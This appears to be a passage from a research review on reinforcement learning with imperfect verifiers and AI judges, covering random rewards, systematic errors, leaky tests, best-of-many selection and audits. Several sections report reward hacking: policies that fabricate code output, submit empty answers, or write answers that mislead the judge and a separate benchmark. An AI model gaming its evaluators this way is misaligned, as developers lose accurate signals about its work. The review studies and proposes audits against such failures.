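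Plesner and colleagues got almost the same score on GPQA's science questions whether they flipped none of the groups (60.0%), 5% (60.4%) or 30% (60.3%). The untrained model scored 54.0%. These were single runs tested on 198 questions, too few to show that noise did no harm.

### Why accuracy alone doesn't make a good teacher

Pairwise accuracy depends on which answer scores higher but not on the size of the gap. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues (2025) proved that a policy improves extremely slowly if the reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to write, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. A policy can improve faster with a less accurate reward model whose scores vary more.

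Suppose one reward model scores every correct answer 0.51 and every incorrect one 0.50. Its pairwise accuracy is 100%. A second one gives a 1 to 80% of correct answers and 20% of incorrect ones, and a 0 to the rest, so its accuracy is 80%. In a basic policy update, without GRPO's division by the standard deviation, the push towards correct answers is proportional to the gap between the average scores of correct and incorrect answers. That gap is 0.01 for the first reward model and 0.60 for the second, so training with the less accurate one is initially 60 times faster.

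GRPO's division would remove this difference, because it puts small and large gaps on the same scale. It can't help when all the scores in a group are identical, and it also amplifies variation unrelated to correctness. Variance is useful only if some of it comes from differences in correctness. Rewards assigned by coin toss have the highest variance possible for a yes-or-no verifier, but they contain no information about which answers are right.

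The variance also depends on the policy. A reward model that detects only clumsy mistakes will give varied scores to a weak policy's answers and nearly equal scores to a strong policy's. Razin and colleagues conclude that a reward model can't be evaluated separately from the policy it will train. A benchmark score near 50% is therefore a warning sign, but a high score doesn't guarantee that the policy will learn.

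### Why random rewards improved some Qwen models

One well-known result seems to contradict all of this. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by giving each answer a 50% chance of a reward of 1 regardless of its content, so *J* was exactly 0. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose by 21.4 points from 49.4%, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Rewarding only answers that matched a known wrong answer raised accuracy by 24.1 points.

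The effect depended on the model and the test. Random and incorrect rewards rarely helped Llama or OLMo models and often made them worse. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, the weak and spurious rewards changed Qwen's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, well short of the gain from correct rewards.

Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model writing Python code more often. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code. Those answers were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. After training with random rewards, up to 95.6% of its answers contained code. If the accuracy of answers with and without code had stayed the same, this increase alone would have added about 10 points. Without any training, making the model begin every answer with "Let's solve this using Python." added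 15 points.

The low starting score therefore reflects both the model's ability and the way it was answering. According to the team's web page, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, an irrelevant prompt alone raised the MATH-500 score by 19.4 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that if reinforcement learning is supposed to improve reasoning, it should at least beat prompting methods that take little compute.

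These findings explain where the extra accuracy could come from, but not why random rewards would bring it out. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

**Clipping.** GRPO usually clips updates, which limits how much one update can change a token's probability relative to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a token with a probability of 0.6 can rise to 0.72, but one at 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Shao and colleagues argue that this favours habits the model already has, such as writing code. When they removed clipping, the runs no longer improved consistently. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found instead that runs of the same model often improved without clipping and could get worse with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, which is too few to produce the gains by their calculation.

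**Memorised test questions.** Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, according to figures that Gupta and Joshi collected. Training on random rewards might only have made memorised solutions easier to produce. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this explanation on newly generated arithmetic problems. As the sign of *J* predicts, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards gave unstable results, and inverted rewards made it collapse quickly.

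Chen and colleagues also saw gains from random rewards in QwQ-32B and in a Llama model that had learned from a stronger model's answers. They argue that random rewards do less damage when most of a model's answers are already correct, because fewer wrong answers get rewarded by accident. Qwen2.5-Math-7B barely improved when trained on harder problems. However, the argument doesn't by itself explain why random rewards would make a model better.

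How much a model gains from random rewards may depend partly on what it is ready to learn. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of OLMo-2 on the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times each. One version came from the end of the main training stage and the other from slightly later, when training on more specialised material had begun. When the later version had written the answers, the earlier one gained an average of 2.9 points on synthetic arithmetic problems and the later one gained 13.7. Neither the answers nor the rewards can explain that difference, and memorised test questions are unlikely to explain it because the problems were synthetic.

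Mao and colleagues also replaced the questions with random tokens. One run still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, but no run rose above 23% without it. They attribute the gain to random updates sometimes strengthening a useful behaviour that the prompt already brings out.

None of these explanations accounts for every result, but most of them involve abilities the model already had. The results also vary a lot between runs. When the later OLMo version trained on the earlier one's answers, its best run reached 80%, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. A developer would need correct labels to know which run to keep, but a reward near chance matters mainly when those labels are missing.

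Results from training on random rewards are therefore weak evidence that judges near chance are good enough for training, and stronger evidence that a rise in a Qwen model's score doesn't prove the reward was informative. Gupta and Joshi found that 44 of the 46 training studies they surveyed used a Qwen model. They recommend testing more than one model family and comparing results against a random reward.

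### The assumption behind the hopeful results

The optimistic results depend on the verifier's errors being independent of what the policy learns to write. In the equation, an answer's chance of acceptance on a given prompt depends only on whether it is correct. The coin tosses in Rad et al. and the flips in Plesner et al. meet this condition by design. The policy can't learn to trigger a coin toss, so no wrong answer has a lasting advantage over another.

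An AI judge's errors can depend on an answer's length, formatting or persuasive but false steps, so *J* can change as the policy changes, even if the judge stays the same. A *J* of 0.1 measured before training predicts only the average direction of the first updates, because later updates depend on which wrong answers the judge accepts and how easily the policy can learn to write them.

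## What happens when the reward's errors are systematic?

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error systematic if it depends on something in the question or answer other than correctness, such as a format or a keyword. A judge that consistently overrates confident answers makes this kind of error. Unlike random errors, systematic errors keep rewarding the same kind of wrong answer, so training can make that kind increasingly common.

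### How a good average hides a bad class of answers

Suppose 20% of a policy's answers are correct, 78% are wrong in ordinary ways, and 2% are wrong but end with a convincing, empty claim to have checked the result. The verifier accepts 70% of the correct answers, 30% of the ordinary wrong ones, and 95% of the wrong ones that claim a check. Its *J* is 0.38, and its pairwise accuracy is a seemingly respectable 69%.

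If a developer repeatedly trains the policy to imitate its own accepted answers, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by its acceptance rate, then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

| Round | Correct | Ordinary wrong | Wrong with false check | Answers accepted | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 78% | 2% | 39% | 69% |
| 4 | 68% | 9% | 23% | 72% | 47% |
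| 10 | 32% | under 1% | 68% | 87% | 38% |
| 20 | 2% | 0% | 98% | 94% | 38% |

Training goes well at first because it removes the ordinary mistakes. But the ratio of false checks to correct answers grows by 36% every round, and by round 8 the false checks outnumber the correct answers. The verifier doesn't change, but its accuracy falls below 50% because the policy's remaining wrong answers are mostly the ones the verifier prefers. The reward rises in every round, so a developer watching only the reward would see steady progress.

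In this example the verifier accepts one kind of wrong answer more often than correct ones, but training can fail even without that bias. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones. Correct answers and accepted errors earn the same reward, but a policy can't adjust their probabilities separately because the same parameters produce all its answers. An update that raises the probability of correct answers relative to rejected ones may raise the probability of accepted errors even more. Once those errors are common, they also contribute more to the next update.

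The share of errors among the accepted answers at the start therefore matters. In one of their simulations, correctness improved when that share was 10%, improved and then declined when it was 30%, and declined throughout when it was 50%. They also trained a small language model to replace digits according to rules, using a verifier that checked only the last two digits. The prompts contained a hint with a wrong beginning and a correct ending. After training, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

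### Delay, plateau or collapse

Egashira and colleagues introduced different errors into an otherwise perfect verifier to see which ones do lasting damage. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers, setting the difficulty so that the models began at about 20% correct and reached about 90% with accurate rewards.

Rejecting correct answers mostly delayed learning, even when the rejections were systematic. In an extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic, while OLMo learned to fool the language detector.

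Wrongly accepting answers did more harm. When the verifier accepted any answer close enough to the right number, it was soon accepting nearly everything, and learning stalled. In another experiment, the verifier accepted any answer containing a chosen word. According to figures Gupta and Joshi collected, accuracy was 85.6% with accurate rewards, 64.3% when the word was "Certainly", and 0.6% when it was "python".

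A model can put "Certainly" in front of a sound calculation, but to use the word "python", the models wrote code they could not run and then made up its output. Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with conditional advantage, the average advantage that answers containing a pattern would receive from a perfect verifier. Rewarding a common pattern with a negative conditional advantage made training collapse, while rewarding one with a positive value usually led to a plateau. Rare patterns with a negative value tended to disappear.

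The error rate did not predict these outcomes. When the team made the verifier accept near misses on only one side of the right number, the verifier made fewer errors at the start of training, but the policy ended up worse. A one-sided error pushes every estimate in the same direction. Rad and colleagues advise developers to measure *J* early in training, which would detect a useless verifier but not this problem.

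### A leaky test suite

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, studied errors that already existed in the tests for MBPP's Python tasks, rather than planted ones. Each task comes with about three tests, and some wrong programs pass them all. Such a program earns a reward every time the policy writes it.

Zhang trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on the same 250 tasks. One copy earned rewards for passing the original, leaky tests, and the other for passing a separate set of about 105 tests per task. The setups were otherwise identical, and Zhang ran each five times for 400 steps. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons, fixing them in advance so that the results could not influence the choice.

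The copy trained on the leaky tests earned 8.37 percentage points more reward during training than the copy trained on the stricter tests. When both were scored with the stricter tests on 292 other tasks, it finished 0.20 points behind (90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 points behind). Both copies had improved, but there was no measurable difference in skill between them, so the extra reward reflected easier tests.

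Zhang examined all 2,821 programs that had earned a reward from the leaky tests but failed the stricter ones. About 48% (interval 36% to 61%) were truly wrong. Many of the others failed because the stricter tests were faulty, used invalid inputs or expected a different convention. Part of the 8.37-point gap therefore comes from errors in the stricter tests.

On 47 new tasks whose original tests were also leaky, the copy trained on leaky tests scored 1.6 points lower, which is some sign of harm. But the difference reversed when Zhang repeated the experiment with a DeepSeek model, and it was inconclusive with a Llama model.

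Training did not seem to teach the models these mistakes. The share of rewards going to suspect programs did not grow over 400 steps, or over 800 in the two models that Zhang trained for longer, although a modest increase could have gone undetected in the longer Llama runs. Zhang also sampled the three models before training and looked at 11 tasks where false rewards persisted. On nine, the wrong programs that passed the leaky tests already produced the typical wrong output at least as often as they did after training.

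Models from three developers share the same mistakes. Zhang suggests that models trained on similar data come to represent the world in similar ways, and so fail in similar ways. If so, a task description that is easy to misread in a particular way will mislead all of them, and they will all receive the false reward if the tests don't catch the misreading.

This result is much milder than the collapses in the arithmetic experiments, probably because each gap in the tests belongs to one task. A program that exploits a missing test for sorting a list gets no reward on a task about dates, so the policy can't learn an exploit that works on every task, as it can when a judge scores a certain phrase or tone too highly. Gupta and Joshi draw the same distinction from the studies they surveyed. Errors tied to particular inputs erode accuracy slowly or stay bounded, while errors that the policy can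 learn to trigger cause plateaus and collapses. The leaky-suite result covers only small models, short tasks and short training runs.

### Policies trained against AI judges

An AI judge's weaknesses are more likely to apply to every prompt. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied policies trained against such a judge on general requests that have no answer key. They used 0-to-9 scores from a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a stand-in for the truth and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them. They then trained three policies against the smaller judges and checked the results with gpt-oss-120b.

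Before policy training, the judges looked similar. The table gives their agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

| Judge used as the reward | Agreement | Policy's score from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Non-reasoning, 14B | 87.8 | Declined after a peak |
| Non-reasoning, 14B, with rubrics | 89.7 | Also failed to hold up |
| Reasoning, 8B, trained without gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 86.0 | Also failed to hold up |
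| Reasoning, 8B, trained on gpt-oss-120b's reasoning | 89.3 | Became very high |

Every kind of judge ended up giving its policies almost the highest possible score. With non-reasoning judges, those scores increasingly differed from gpt-oss-120b's. This is reward hacking, in which a policy earns reward without doing what the developer intended. Larger non-reasoning judges delayed it, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. The judges in the second and fourth rows had almost the same agreement on a fixed test but led to opposite results, so such a test can reveal little about how training with a judge will turn out.

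The Llama policy in the last row learned to write answers that misled gpt-oss-120b into giving high scores, and all 100 answers the team inspected used the same approach. The policies in that row had seemed successful until the team read their answers. Rewriting gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against this approach did not help.

The same answers also misled a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, where GPT-4.1 compares each answer with one from Gemini 2.0 Flash, this 8-billion-parameter policy won about 90% of the comparisons, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. It scored 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts. A second Llama policy, trained against a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 91% on creative writing and 86% on the harder prompts.

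The reasoning judges did not prevent reward hacking in this experiment. They had learned from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and probably inherited some of its blind spots, so the policy could find weaknesses that both judges shared, and the stronger judge could not expose the failure. People noticed it by reading the answers, which worked because the answers were plainly bad. A subtly wrong proof would be much harder to notice.

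Reinforcement learning can find such weaknesses even when a reference answer is available. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 5 of 10 training runs against an AI judge on mathematics collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. In another, rewording a policy's answers removed 43% of the reward the policy had gained from a process reward model.

### Choosing the best of many samples

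A verifier's systematic errors also matter when no training takes place. If a system samples many answers and keeps the one the verifier scores highest, it selects for answers the verifier overrates as well as for correct ones.

Brown and colleagues showed in 2024 that the chance of finding at least one correct answer keeps rising over thousands of samples, while majority voting and reward models stop benefiting after a few hundred. Zhang recounts that, in the same year, Stroebl and colleagues showed that false positives limit the gains from sampling until an answer passes, and that no amount of computing power removes this limit.

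The ceiling follows from a short calculation. Let *p* be the share of the policy's answers that are correct. The verifier accepts a share

*a* = true positive rate × *p* + false positive rate × (1 − *p*)

of all answers. If the system draws up to *N* answers and submits the first one accepted, its chance of being right is

(true positive rate × *p* / *a*) × (1 − (1 − *a*)^*N*).

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first, the share of accepted answers that are correct, doesn't depend on *N*, so it limits accuracy however many samples are drawn. Suppose a policy is right 5% of the time and the verifier accepts 80% of correct answers and 5% of wrong ones. The system is right 27% of the time with 10 samples and 46% with either 100 or a million. On a harder problem that the policy solves 1% of the time, the ceiling is 14%.

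Tests with few samples can miss the limit that a verifier's false positives place on success. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) proves that the success lost to false positives is at most *N* times the average false positive rate, where *N* is the number of samples. With a false positive rate of 0.1% and 10 samples, the loss is at most one percentage point, so the verifier looks almost perfect. With 1,000 samples, the bound is 100 percentage points, which doesn't limit the loss at all.

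Gains from sampling more answers can reverse if the system submits the one with the highest score. Suppose 30% of answers are correct, 69% are wrong and score lower than the correct ones, and 1% are wrong but score highest. The system is right only if it draws at least one correct answer and none of the high-scoring wrong ones. Its success rate rises from 30% with one sample to 88% with 10, then falls to 37% with 100 and 5% with 300, because larger samples are more likely to include a high-scoring wrong answer.

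Even random errors do more damage in selection than in training. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) sampled 32 answers from a small model for each of 512 grade-school problems and used verifiers of varying quality to choose among them.

| How the answer was chosen | Correct |
|---|---|
| No selection | 20.9% |
| Perfect verifier | 77.2% |
| 10% of verdicts flipped | 53.1% |
| 30% of verdicts flipped | 28.7% |
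| 50% of verdicts flipped | 21.1% |
| Verifier that checks only the format | 21.3% |
| Majority vote, no verifier | 45.5% |

Flipping 30% of verdicts left selection with only 14% of the possible gain and made it worse than a plain majority vote. In a training experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a Qwen model kept about 95% of its improvement when the rewards were flipped on 40% of questions. Training averages over thousands of verdicts, while in selection a single mistaken verdict could decide the answer. Combining the verifier with voting, as in the MATH experiments, recovers some of that averaging.

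The format checker's verdicts are perfectly consistent and describe a real property of each answer, but they are no better than coin tosses for choosing the correct one.

Selection is least reliable on the hardest problems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows that the more attempts a policy needs before one passes, the more likely the passing answer is to be a false positive. Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and 2% of wrong ones. If one answer in 10 passes, 18% of the passing answers are wrong, but if one in 40 passes, 80% are. Developers who collect rare passing answers to hard problems as training data may therefore be collecting mostly wrong answers.

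### What an audit needs

Developers can reasonably argue that they don't need a perfect reward if they can catch its failures early, and that a small set of hard prompts with trusted labels might be enough to do that. The evidence partly supports this, but such an audit has demanding requirements.

The labels must come from outside the verifier. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of training, including every prompt, answer, verdict and update, can't in general show whether any accepted answers are wrong. Suppose the same verifier accepts only correct answers in one world and some wrong answers in another. Training would be identical in both worlds and leave the same record, because it doesn't depend on whether the answers are actually correct. Developers usually know more than the record contains, for example that a blank page is not a proof, but that knowledge is itself a source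 of labels from outside the verifier.

A policy is more likely to learn to exploit a judge's errors when the prompts are hard. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small policy against seven AI judges that compared its answers with a reference. In 7 of 12 matched pairs of runs, the policy exploited the judge on hard prompts but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. This is because GRPO gives an accepted answer a larger advantage when the judge rejects most of the others in its group. A worthless answer that the judge accepted therefore received about 2.6 times as much advantage on hard prompts as on easy ones.

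The answers must come from the policy that is about to be trained. A flaw in the judge has no effect if the policy never writes the answers that trigger it. Lyu and colleagues therefore calculate a flaw's exposure, which is the expected number of times the judge will reward it in one training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers that trigger the flaw × share of those the judge accepts.

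With 256 answers per step, a flaw that 1% of them trigger and that works 80% of the time has an exposure of about 2 (256 × 0.01 × 0.8). In all 12 main runs with exploitation, the policy first exploited the flaw with the highest exposure. The flaw with the judge's highest false positive rate was exploited first in only six. A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers did not predict whether the policy would exploit it. Of two related judges, the policy exploited the more accurate one in all three runs on hard prompts and the less accurate one in one.

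This audit had advantages that a developer may lack. Lyu and colleagues had a list of 14 known flaws to check. They also had to teach the policy to trigger these flaws, because only 19 of its 174,760 original answers did. The calculation predicts only the first flaw that a policy will exploit. In several runs another flaw later became dominant, so developers need to repeat the audit as the policy changes.

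Auditors also need to sort the errors they find by type. In the example with the false checks, 5% of accepted answers contain a false check at the start of training, so a random sample of 60 would include at least one about 95% of the time, along with about 36 ordinary errors. By round 4, the share of accepted answers that are correct has risen from 36% to 66%. An auditor who recorded only that figure would conclude that training was going well and miss the warning sign, which is that answers with a false check have grown from 5% to 30% of those accepted.

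For code, an audit can take little compute. Before training, Zhang drew 16 programs per task from the model and counted how many passed the leaky tests but failed the stricter ones. This count predicted which tasks would later produce false rewards, with a rank correlation of 0.80, but not how much harm those rewards would do.

Once an audit finds errors, developers can use its labels to correct training. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) compares ways to allocate a fixed number of accurate checks on programming problems. Checking the groups with the fewest passing answers first reduced reward hacking to nearly zero within about ten steps. Checking groups in random order used about twice as many labels and left the hacking rate between 36% and 52%.

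The size of the correction mattered as much as the choice of groups. Suppose two of eight programs pass a weak test by cheating, and the audit catches both. If the correction lowers their reward from 1 to 0, all eight have the same reward and the policy learns nothing from the group. If it lowers their reward to −1, the update pushes the policy away from cheating as strongly as the uncorrected reward would have pushed it towards cheating.

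Partial audits can work in simple settings. In the digit task, Moya and colleagues raised final accuracy from 2.2% to 97.2% by auditing every accepted answer, and to 95.2% by auditing a quarter of them. Egashira and colleagues replaced their faulty verifier with a perfect one at regular intervals. Doing this every 10 steps repaired most of the damage in runs that would otherwise have plateaued, but preventing a collapse required doing it every second step.

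All these experiments used tasks on which a program could supply the correct labels. When no program can, a developer might ask a stronger AI judge to do the audit. Zhang tried this with wrong programs that had passed the leaky tests. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated a correct program above a wrong one about 89% of the time when small models had written them, but only 62% of the time when it had written them itself. Another recent judge, MiMo-v2.5-Pro, scored 79% on small models' programs and 64% on its own. When the two judges swapped programs, their scores stayed between 59% and 64%, so it is more likely that stronger models' errors are harder to see than that judges favour their own work. The comparison covers only two judges and one set of short tasks. If the result holds more widely, auditing a strong policy will take better tests, formal proofs or expert time, all of which are scarcest on hard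 problems.
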